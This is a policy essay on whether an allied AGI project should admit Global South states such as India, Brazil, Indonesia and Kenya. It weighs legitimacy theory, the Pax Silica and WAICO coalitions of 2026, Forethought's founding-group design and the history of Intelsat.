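# Legitimacy gains from including Global South states in an allied AGI project

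## Allied AGI projects, legitimacy, and the AI coalitions of 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people can do. In an allied AGI project, the United States and a number of allied governments would fund the development of AGI and oversee it through a joint board. The board would have to decide when to train a larger model, who may use the result, how to divide the money, and how to guard the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which give anyone who copies them the model itself). No such project exists. Private companies build the most capable systems today, and a few researchers, including a group at the nonprofit Forethought, have proposed projects run jointly by several governments.

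The obvious members of an allied AGI project are rich countries that already make the models, the chips, or the machines that make the chips. But a system that could do most paid mental work would affect the economy and security of every country, and most people live in countries that would have no part in building it. This raises the questions of whether the founders should also admit states such as India, Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya, and whether the rest of the world would accept the project more readily if they did.

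Diplomats group these four under the label "Global South", meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The label is loose enough that a coalition can claim Global South members without admitting a poor country. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, for example, belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus at the United Nations, although they are richer per head than most of Europe. The countries of the Global South also do not form a bloc. Many practise non-alignment, the policy of dealing with all the great powers without joining any of their blocs. India and Indonesia helped to invent this policy during the Cold War, and Indian officials now usually call it strategic autonomy.

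### Two pairs of terms for legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. An institution has sociological legitimacy to the degree that states and people accept its authority, and normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance by some moral standard. The paper's own standard has three main parts: the institution must not violate basic human rights, no feasible alternative may do clearly better, and its conduct must match its stated aims. Buchanan and Keohane did not think the consent of governments was enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice about signing. On that view, if Kenya or Indonesia joined an AGI project, that would be good evidence that the project had won some acceptance, but rather weak evidence that it deserved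 any.

Legitimacy can also be classified by its source. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from taking part in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. He thought Europeans lacked the common identity that leads an outvoted minority to accept the majority's decisions, so the European Union had to rely on its results. An AGI project would be in an even weaker position, because people outside its member states would have no vote in it.

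Suppose the boiler fails in a block of forty flats, and five owners form a committee, choose a contractor and send everyone a bill. If the other thirty-five pay without protest, the committee has sociological legitimacy. It has normative legitimacy if they ought to pay, which depends on things like whether it got honest quotes and split the cost fairly. One owner may pay because she voted on the contractor (input legitimacy), and her neighbour because his radiators are warm again (output legitimacy). After signing the contract, the committee invites a basement owner to its meetings and sends her the minutes, but she can't change the contract or her share of the heat. This is token inclusion, a seat that changes neither the decisions nor the distribution of benefits.

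### Pax Silica

Two AI coalitions of 2026 show how governments respond when a great power invites them to join. The American one is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI: critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, factories and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. India signed on 20 February, and News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) counts it as the tenth signatory.

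The large expansion came at a summit in Washington in late June, where Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the initiative, announced nine new parties (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). Four were European (Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the European Commission), and the others were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. Jewish Insider put the total at 22, but Helberg said 24 in IANS's *AI security* (2026), and ITIF counted 25 by August. None of the 21 members that The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named in June is African.

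Membership carries few legal obligations and has so far brought few benefits. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, described the framework as non-binding. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. Early talk had put the Pax Silica Fund at a trillion dollars, but Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) reported in September that actual commitments came to at most $250 million. There was also a port-logistics pilot in Panama, a training scheme with Stanford University and a proposed AI hub in the Philippines. India had received nothing. Syed Akbaruddin, formerly India's ambassador to the United Nations, told the paper that India hoped to bid once projects became visible, but did not want to trade dependence on China for dependence on the United States.

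Helberg described Pax Silica to IANS as flexible and as a "two-way street" in which members help to set the priorities. The next step suggests that some members will help more than others. On 15 November 2026 the State Department gathered ten states at a "Founders Retreat" in California, where they signed the San Francisco Declaration. The ten were exactly the states that had belonged in February, when India joined: the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Those who came in June did not sign. In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduced, the signatories agreed to set up working groups among themselves, and five are on the table:

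- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
- adoption of AI in key sectors;
- supply-chain cooperation;
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs;
- security and resilience.

The groups are still proposals. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants at the retreat discussed what they might deliver within six months.

Being a founding member of an AGI project matters if the state writes the rules and holds rights that later joiners lack. India, as one of the ten, has come closer to that position in an American-led AI body than any of the other three countries, but no such rights have appeared yet.

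The declaration's "Super Intelligence" supply chains are AI supply chains. President Trump signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026), and American officials now write "Super Intelligence" for what others call "AI". The term could lead readers to think that the ten signatory governments had agreed to build a superintelligence, but none of the five proposed groups has the job of building a model.

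### WAICO

China's answer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European standards project in China. Of the 37 members, 13 are African, 16 Asian (including Russia), five Latin American or Caribbean and three European. SESEC cited a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China alone accounts for much of that.

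On paper, WAICO is more of an institution than Pax Silica. It has legal personality, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, and any state may join. It is meant to build AI skills and capacity in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the United Nations in governing the technology. Its leadership and governance were still unsettled when SESEC wrote, so nobody could yet tell how much influence a Council vote would give a member. SESEC also noted that most members have little AI capability of their own, and left open whether the result would be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese standards. WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, also risks token inclusion.

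The signatories nonetheless talk about having a say. In Antara News' *Indonesia joins China-initiated global AI cooperation body* (2026), Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, argued that his country needed direct involvement in global AI governance if the technology was to serve everyone fairly. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, opens with President Tokayev of Kazakhstan telling the Shanghai conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". The commentary attributes Kazakhstan's double membership to its need for technology from both superpowers and a say in the rules, which in Scharpf's terms is a demand for both output and input legitimacy.

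Kazakhstan is so far the only state in both coalitions, and American officials do not like it. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser American document. According to the draft, a country could not belong to both Pax Silica and initiatives with conflicting expectations, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when, or in what final form, the letter would go out, and RUSI still counted Kazakhstan in both coalitions in late October. Even as a draft, the letter shows the difficulty for an allied AGI project, since Washington was preparing to tell governments that the two schemes were at odds, while Indonesia's minister had said in July that they were not necessarily so.

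### Who has joined what

The table shows the four countries' status in the two coalitions and in two older groups, BRICS and the G20. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, and its members' obligations to one another are relevant to whether they could safely share an American-led project. The G20 is the forum of the world's largest economies.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO | BRICS (as of 2025) | G20 |
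|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member since February 2026 | Not a member | Member | Member |
| Brazil | Not a member | Founding signatory | Member | Member |
| Indonesia | Not a member; in talks in July 2026 | Founding signatory | Member since January 2025 | Member |
| Kenya | Not a member | Founding signatory | Not a member | Only through the African Union's seat |

*Membership of Pax Silica and WAICO as of late October 2026.*

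Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026) reports that Indonesia had yet to join Pax Silica, though its minister said in Shanghai that the country "remains involved" in it. Its link to Washington is a bilateral trade agreement of February 2026, with provisions on data flows and cybersecurity. RUSI later found that only Kazakhstan was in both Pax Silica and WAICO, which confirms that Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya remained outside Pax Silica and India outside WAICO.

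The evidence that Kenya signed is thinner. Bu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, reported for Reuters on the day of the signing that ten African countries had signed, but did not name them. SESEC's list, which draws on China's foreign ministry, names ten African founders, including Kenya. Because the two counts match, Kenya's entry is very probably right.

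Of India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, only India is in Pax Silica, the American coalition. The other three are founding signatories of WAICO, the Chinese one. This is weak evidence about what they would do if the United States offered them a real share in an AGI project. Pax Silica is about mines, ports and chip factories, so a state with little to sell along that chain might stay out for commercial reasons. WAICO costs its members little and is open to every country. Still, the record is evidence against assuming that large developing countries are waiting for an American invitation and would drop their other ties to accept it.

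Neither coalition is building AGI or plans to. The governments that signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, whose text Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, agreed to favour light regulation, strengthen supply chains and attract private investment. They also discussed wider access to computing power, support for trusted models, and joint research on energy, minerals and chips. The statement does not provide for a jointly owned model or joint decisions about what anyone trains. The US government kept control of the most capable American systems. In the month of the summit, The National reported, the Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to disable its two newest models for "any foreign national", which includes citizens of Pax Silica partners. A State Department representative told the paper that protecting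 critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in them, and that the coalition was based on that understanding.

An allied AGI project would have to share much more than this, and writers disagree about whom to share it with. Those who favour a small founding group want a few close allies to write the rules and run the project, and to win over other countries mainly through safe results and a share of the benefits. Advocates of wider membership reply that countries will not accept decisions of this size from a body they have no part in, so some Global South states should hold seats from the start. Sceptics expect those seats to be token whatever the founders intend, because the United States and its closest allies would keep the models, the chips and the deciding votes.

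## The case for a small founding group

The case for a small founding group depends on a prediction that a larger group would take too long to assemble, or that the United States would refuse to join one, so holding out for it would probably end in an American project with no foreign members. This argument does not require the small group to be fair to everyone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a list of members, a division of shares and a draft treaty, so a reader can check what each country would get. Forethought published it in January as work in progress that it did not plan to take further, and warned that the specifics were almost certainly off.

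Forethought ranked its goals for an AGI project. The first was political feasibility, and the second was at least a brief monopoly on AGI, so that the developers could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking them. The third was preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The fourth was sharing benefits with countries outside the project, chiefly to give them less reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety or threaten war, though Forethought added that sharing was also fairer. The last was to avoid locking in major decisions, and the list did not include giving the rest of the world a say.

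### Nine founders and everyone else

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan is just as essential, but Forethought leaves it out to improve the chance that China will join later. The smaller democracies would first agree among themselves, since together they could bargain harder with the United States. They would then settle terms with the United States before inviting everyone else. Any country or company could buy in as a non-founding member.

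Members' votes would follow their shares of the equity, which Forethought divides like this:

| Holder | Share | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Reserved for them; half split equally by country, half by population |
| Later members and companies | 23% | For sale in stages; companies get no votes |

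Forethought's draft treaty lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of members, so it is unclear whether the reserved 10 percent would carry votes. Either way, the amounts are small. If 180 countries qualified, the half split equally would give each of them about 0.03 percent. In all, India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1 percent, and Kenya would get less than a tenth of 1 percent.

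A country would need to have contributed more than 1 percent of the investment to sit on the board of governors. Forethought guesses that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, a board seat would cost over $10 billion, and Kenya's annual GDP is not much more than $100 billion. A few large developing countries, such as India or Brazil, could perhaps pay, but the offer of later membership is close to meaningless for most of the others.

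A simple majority would settle most questions, and the United States would have one by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty has the two-thirds vote but not the separate count of founders. Major decisions include which values the developers train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. In the overview of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought says it hopes to get most of the benefit of an international project by giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

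Votes would be of little use if the United States could seize the data centres as soon as they had produced AGI. Forethought therefore adds physical checks. Half of the project's computing power would sit outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. Countries that joined later could buy votes, but without a kill switch or a part of the weights, they would have no way to act if the United States ignored a vote.

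A country that stayed out of the project entirely could still be in good standing. It would have to agree not to attack members and not to train any model using more than 10^27 calculations without the project's permission. In return it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the project. Under the draft treaty, the members would decide which countries were in good standing, and non-members would have no vote.

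Forethought calls its own proposed founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The group's nine members have about 760 million people, or some 9 percent of humanity. Forethought says it is not happy about this, but that a restricted group may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, when the alternative is one country making every decision. It rates its plan as more legitimate than an American project and less legitimate than one led by the United Nations. It still prefers its plan to the UN version, which it considers less feasible, more exposed to stalemate in the Security Council and likely to need more concessions to authoritarian governments.

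### Would wider representation be worth much?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) responds to people who think the founders should aim for global democracy anyway. If the first AGI project could improve its own systems so fast that no government could resist it, it could become a world government in all but name. Forethought argues that avoiding a dictatorship would then matter most, and that a coalition of democracies would achieve most of the possible gain in representation. Moving from one person in charge to a hundred million people with representation is a gain of eight powers of ten, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds about one more. Most of the beings the project will affect have not been born yet, and neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent them.

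The calculation comes out this way because Forethought measures representation in powers of ten, as a stand-in for the diversity of moral views on the board. That may be reasonable if the worry is the long-run future of civilisation. It is much less reasonable as a basis for asking people to accept the project's authority, since a farmer in Bihar could object that she is included only in the last power of ten.

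Forethought's most controversial point is that voters in the countries most likely to join an AGI project show less support for authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the likely member countries. But these answers are a loose guide to how governments would behave on a board with weighted votes. The point is also an argument against giving everyone on Earth an equal vote, which is very different from giving a few seats to India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, all of which choose their governments in contested elections. Forethought holds its conclusions weakly, and only if the project becomes a world government.

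### Intelsat, from 11 members to 132

Forethought based its design on the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network. A few rich countries wrote Intelsat's rules and most of the developing world joined afterwards, so it is the best historical test of starting with a small group.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the origins of Intelsat. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and his government wanted to reach the new states of Africa and Asia before the Soviet Union did. It also wanted to stop AT&T from building a satellite system that would have mainly served rich countries, where most of the traffic was. Congress passed the enabling law in August 1962. Within a month, the government had decided to leave the United Nations and developing countries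 out of the negotiations, although serving developing countries was a large part of the reason for a global system. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would stall talks at the UN. They wanted votes weighted by use and expected developing countries to insist on one vote each. They also thought the serious opposition would come from Europe, which had cable and radio networks to protect.

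The founders signed interim agreements in August 1964, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) lists eleven countries that were bound from the first day: the United States, Canada, Japan and eight European states, including the Vatican. Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it covered, which negotiators had set from estimates of international telephone traffic. The United States started with just over 60 percent. A seat on the governing committee required a quota of 1.5 percent, held alone or jointly with other members. On fourteen important matters, the largest member needed 12.5 votes from others besides its own. On a few of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 after sixty days, so that the Europeans could delay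 a decision but not block it permanently.

The important clause for latecomers capped the combined quotas of states outside the original list at 17 percent, however many joined. The founders' quotas shrank proportionally to make room, but the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent.

Developing countries joined quickly on these terms. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Algeria, Ethiopia and Sudan were among those that signed in the first six months, and Pakistan and Nigeria acceded later in 1965. Their shares were tiny. After small countries pressed for more than token membership, the committee began in 1966 to admit new small members with a 0.05 percent share, whatever their expected use.

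Intelsat's members aired their resentments in 1969, when they met in Washington to negotiate permanent terms. In the *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Switzerland, a founder, reminded delegates that Intelsat had grown from a small number of industrialised countries to 67 members, but that about half of the world's telecommunications administrations had still been unable to join. Malaysia objected to regional satellite systems, arguing that a few rich nations would use them to take the profitable traffic and leave poor nations to bear the cost of the global system. Indonesia wanted to keep the option of having its own satellite to serve its more than 3,000 islands.

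By then developing countries had a place in the talks, and Algeria, India, Mexico and Nigeria made up four of the seven members of the group that reorganised Committee I's agenda. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, took management away from the American company Comsat, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote, although votes on the board that ran the system still went by share. Malaysia lost on regional systems, because the new text included a procedure for setting them up. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential papers, records that 73 of the 79 members approved the text, four abstained and none voted against.

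Developing countries gained mainly from the service itself. By 1994 Intelsat had 132 member governments, according to White House economists of the time, and served more than 219 countries and territories. The service was also cheap, because Intelsat could not charge some countries more than others. When competition pushed prices down on the busy routes between rich countries, they fell in poor countries too, where Forethought thinks they would otherwise have been much higher. Goldschmidt's *The Entry of New Satellite Carriers in International Telecommunications* found that, of the companies hoping to compete with Intelsat in the 1980s, only Panamsat had designed its service mainly for developing countries. The arrangement lasted as long as the rich members supported it. They privatised Intelsat in 2001, once the Cold War was over and they had cheaper options.

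Intelsat's history is decent evidence for starting small. Developing countries that had no part in writing its first rules got satellite service, and within five years they were helping to rewrite those rules. But in the 1960s the United States needed ground stations on these countries' territory, and radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country. An AGI project would need Dutch lithography machines and perhaps Korean memory chips, but nothing comparable from Kenya. The rivalry with China over developing countries' goodwill may give them back some of that leverage.

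The promise to renegotiate was also easier to believe in 1964. Everyone, including the Americans, expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence it would have lost anyway. Forethought concedes that if the American lead in AI grows, Washington may be less willing to make such a trade. Its draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent terms, five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. But it omits the 1964 agreement's promise that the permanent terms would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and give all parties a chance to shape general policy. The founders could add that promise without giving up much, and it would be worth more to Brazil or Indonesia than a fraction of a percent of the equity.

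Intelsat is also weaker evidence for the speed of small groups than it first appears. The small group took two years to get from the American law to a signed agreement. The large group, which included dozens of developing countries, took only about three months longer to agree on a text, from the opening of its first conference in February 1969 to May 1971. It had a working organisation and an existing treaty to start from, and ratification took until 1973, but the negotiations did not stall.

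### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield claims legitimacy for an allied project. He proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" in which the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia would join with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to build computing clusters that may cost hundreds of billions of dollars. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and allies joined in three tiers that reflected what they paid and how much access they got.

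He calls a project legitimate if people widely accept it as fair, appropriate or right and if it spreads the benefits of advanced AI broadly. He adds that AI may change societies so deeply that it requires democratic consent. He ranks a private project, a national one and an allied one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, provided several democratically accountable governments form it, and last on feasibility. He did not include a project with wider membership, so the ranking is a reason to prefer the allied project to an American or a corporate one, but it doesn't show how Brazilians or Kenyans would regard the allied project.

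Even the allies would have limited control over decisions. Belfield thinks votes or consensus would risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects Washington to notify and consult its partners and then decide. The partners could object or leave, which would give them some influence because they supply chips, talent and energy. But Dutch voters who disliked a decision could only vote against their own government, which had not made it. The founding members in Forethought's proposal would have firmer rights than these partners.

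Belfield discusses the Global South in a footnote. He says that everyone bears some of the risk of AI, so everyone has a claim to some of the gains. Under the biodiversity treaties, rich countries share benefits in exchange for access to genetic resources. Belfield suggests that poorer countries might strike similar bargains over AI, perhaps in exchange for training data. He leaves open how much bargaining power these countries have.

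### Accountable to whom?

Both proposals rely on governments that answer to their own voters. Elections give a German minister a reason to care how the project affects Germans, but Indonesians cannot vote her out if it wrecks the market for their office work.

Several democracies would find it harder than one to plan a surprise attack or put an AI at the service of a single leader, because somebody would object or leak. That protects outsiders as well as members, and it is a large benefit if the main danger is a dictatorship with superintelligence. It protects outsiders much less where the members' interests agree with each other and conflict with everyone else's, as they might over how much profit to share or whether India has forfeited its good standing. On these questions, outsiders may do worse when ministers listen more closely to their own voters.

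The founders also could not cite the number of countries in good standing as proof that the world had accepted the project. A government that signs to avoid losing all AI-related trade has shown only that it wants the trade. Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about the consent of weak states apply fully here.

The advocates' remaining defence is that a fairer project would never exist, which could be enough under Buchanan and Keohane's test of feasible alternatives. As Forethought argues, the United States would very probably refuse a project under the UN or one with equal votes for all countries. Large groups can form quickly when they require little of their members, as WAICO did with 29 signatories, but members of an AGI project would have to contribute money, accept limits on their own AI industries and maintain tight security.

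That leaves the possibility of ten or twelve founders instead of nine. Forethought's argument that small groups negotiate faster hardly applies to so few extra members, and India joined Pax Silica two months after its launch without holding it up. A better objection is that secrets could leak through a new member, a risk that hardly arises in a non-binding agreement on supply chains. Forethought expects Five Eyes countries to have the least trouble sharing sensitive technology, but it doesn't estimate how much risk a tenth founder would add, or say whether a founder could join without holding part of the weights. Developing countries could still buy shares later, just as they joined Intelsat after its founding. By then, though, the nine might already have chosen the values for the first AGI, and that choice could be much harder to change than a telephone tariff.

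## The case for admitting Global South states as members

Most people who have argued for including the Global South were thinking of conferences, not a project with data centres and a board. One example is Sumaya Nur Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (2023), an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. She wrote it shortly before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, when rich countries held many of their talks on AI in bodies like the G7 and the OECD.

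Adan gave three reasons why those countries preferred to talk among themselves. Small groups of similar countries agree faster. Few countries host the leading AI developers, so those few can deal with most of the risk for now. Rules made in a small group can also spread, as happened with the EU's data protection law and with a minimum corporate tax that went from the OECD and G20 to more than 130 countries.

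Five arguments for admitting Global South states may be underappreciated. Two concern compliance: that AI will eventually spread to many countries, and that governments are more likely to stay committed to rules they helped write. The others are that people affected by AI deserve a say, that their governments know about harms rich countries rarely see, and that governments left out may turn to China.

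Admitting a country to an AGI project would give it votes on what to train and deploy and bring it closer to valuable secrets, whereas adding one to a conference takes only a seat and some drafting time. An argument for inviting a country to a conference may therefore be too weak to justify admitting it to the project.

### Fairness to those who bear the risk

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, come closest to discussing AGI itself. They consider systems that do economically valuable work at or above the human level, and list six ways in which these could hurt the Global South more than other regions:

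- harsher economic conditions;
- more destructive wars;
- longer-lasting dictatorships;
- manipulation on a new scale;
- the subordination of local cultures;
- mass death, if the AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

The economic harm is the easiest to picture. Many poor countries have relied on cheap labour, and a company that can automate its call centre has no reason to keep it in Manila or Nairobi.

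Domestic law would not help much, because people could reach a blocked model through a virtual private network and the data centres running it might be abroad. Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had yet investigated how its own society was using AI. They conclude that these countries have to influence the technology while others are still developing it. *New Global Governance Window* makes the moral case in Amartya Sen's terms, calling it a form of "unfreedom" to shut people out of making the systems that shape their lives.

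This claim is stronger for an AGI project than for a conference, because the project would itself create the risk. But it justifies a seat only if the seat gives some control over the dangerous decisions and the government holding it acts for the people in danger. The second condition is doubtful in many countries, because one of the six harms is repression by the country's own government, which would hold the seat.

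Fairness is also a poor guide to which countries to admit. Weak institutions, recurring war and dependence on labour-intensive exports make a country most vulnerable but also an unlikely candidate for the board. On fairness grounds, the eastern Congo has a better claim than São Paulo. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, national policies, and coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments, but they do not ask for membership of anything like an AGI project.

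### Do states keep the rules they helped to write?

Perhaps the strongest argument for inclusion, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), is that AI rules will have to be global to work, as with climate change or pandemics. Adan's example is a biological design tool that could help someone make a weapon. If one country fails to stop its publication, the whole world is exposed.

That is a good reason to want every country to follow the rules, but it is harder to show that countries follow rules because they helped to write them. Adan cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which seem to have failed because their sponsors excluded other countries. But France walked out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting treaty in 2012. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*,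 a report from the youth advocacy group Encode, Podar, Baffour and colleagues cite the UN's Global Compact for Migration. Several governments abandoned it, including the United States, Australia, Austria and Hungary, although all UN members could take part in negotiating it. Rich countries did much of the damage in all three cases.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a more direct test. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. It opened for signature in September 2024, but by July 2025 none of the five had signed, nor had any other country in the Global Majority (roughly the same countries as the Global South). They may still sign, as ten months is not long for a treaty, but helping to draft it had not been enough to get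 them to sign by then. Signing is rare even when it commits a government to little. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main declarations and initiatives on AI safety.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, give better evidence that developing countries can change rules. Non-aligned states used the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which initially favoured the nuclear powers, to push for a fairer process. In the climate negotiations, developing countries secured the principle that states have different responsibilities according to their means and past emissions. Abungu, Malonza and Adan also warn that governments might come to see highly capable AI as crucial for development, and so could oppose limits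 on training, much as some argued that cutting emissions would hold back growth.

The compliance argument supports admitting a state to an AGI project only if that state could break the rules in a way that matters, and would be less likely to do so as a member than with cheap access to the models. India might meet both conditions. Kenya could obey Forethought's limit of 10^27 calculations without changing its plans. Rules on using AI, such as controls on biological tools, matter in every country, but governments can negotiate those without all of them joining the project. The compliance argument therefore mostly supports wide treaties and gives only a little support to wide membership.

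### Harms that rich countries overlook

Adan points out that some developing countries have gained expertise by gathering and labelling data, and that many have faced problems with AI that are less common elsewhere. Podar and colleagues give the example of M-PESA, a mobile money service that lifted about 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 percent of the total, out of poverty. M-PESA also exposed users to new kinds of fraud and to opaque prices. Podar and colleagues argue that policymakers who have dealt with such problems know things that others miss.

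Local knowledge could also matter when developers choose an AI's values. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue that current models lean towards Western culture because of the text they learn from and the people whose ratings shape their answers, and that further training on local data does little to change the models' foundations. If that is also true of AGI, developers would need to hear from Indonesians before finishing the system.

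This argument applies to a project's choices about values and deployment, but hardly at all to its choices about chips or guarding the weights. Even then, it holds only if the project could not get the knowledge some other way, such as by hiring Kenyan regulators or paying for studies in Jakarta. An advocate might reply that founders can ignore a consultant but not a member with a vote. That is probably true, but it is a point about power, which returns to the argument from fairness.

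Power over the agenda seems to make a difference. India hosted the AI summit in February 2026, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) described it beforehand as the first in the series with a Global Majority host. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?*, India emphasised AI's impact and the distribution of its benefits among nations. The change may not last, since Switzerland hosts next. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* argues that organisers must keep the needs of Global Majority countries on the agenda.

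### China's offer and the danger of unsafe hosting

In 2023 Adan warned that exclusion would leave a vacuum for China to fill, and pointed to a new AI study group in BRICS. Three years later Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya became founding signatories of WAICO, China's organisation. This does not clearly confirm the warning, because the three countries had not been excluded from the Western-led summits. All three attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, as did India, and Kenya also belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes.

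An advocate could fairly say that a place in an AGI project is worth far more than an invitation to a summit. For the rivalry argument to hold, a government would still have to value its place enough to turn down a Chinese offer. No government has faced that choice, so nobody knows whether any would. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, which is a reason to expect governments to try to accept both offers.

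The other danger is that a developer could escape strict rules by moving to a country with weak ones. Podar and colleagues compare this with the 1980s and 1990s, when rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer countries with weaker environmental laws. Abungu, Malonza and Adan describe how a Global South country might become involved in building dangerous AI. It could host a supercomputer or rent out data centre space, its workers could supply the human feedback used in training, or its engineers could adapt a powerful model whose weights the developer had released.

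Most of these countries could not currently host a frontier training run. According to *From Divide to Delivery*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Africa has 18 percent of the world's people and less than 1 percent of its data-centre capacity. India and the Gulf states are more plausible hosts, and they are already in Pax Silica. Adapting an open model takes much less computing power, but a board seat in a project that keeps its weights secret would not stop a country from doing that.

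A seat might give a government a reason to police its data centres, but it would not supply the inspectors. Abungu, Malonza and Adan concede that most Global South countries have never excelled at running well-resourced and efficient agencies. They argue, however, that the most likely hosts, such as India and Singapore, can do so when they think the goal is important enough, and cite tax enforcement as evidence. The rivalry argument therefore supports admitting a few countries with computing power or the money to buy it, but offers little support for admitting Kenya.

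### Two tiers at the summits

The question at the summits has since shifted from whether to invite these countries to what they should be entitled to once there. Access was already unequal at Bletchley, where Britain invited 27 other countries and the EU to the first day, but only some of them joined the leaders' session on the second.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris summit of February 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) propose making the division permanent. The first track would handle the governance of advanced AI. Its members would qualify by criteria such as AI capability, expert talent, regulation, and jurisdiction over leading developers. They would choose the summit hosts and set their track's agenda. The second track would admit more countries, to discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues accept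 that open participation does best on legitimacy, but expect a smaller group to get more done.

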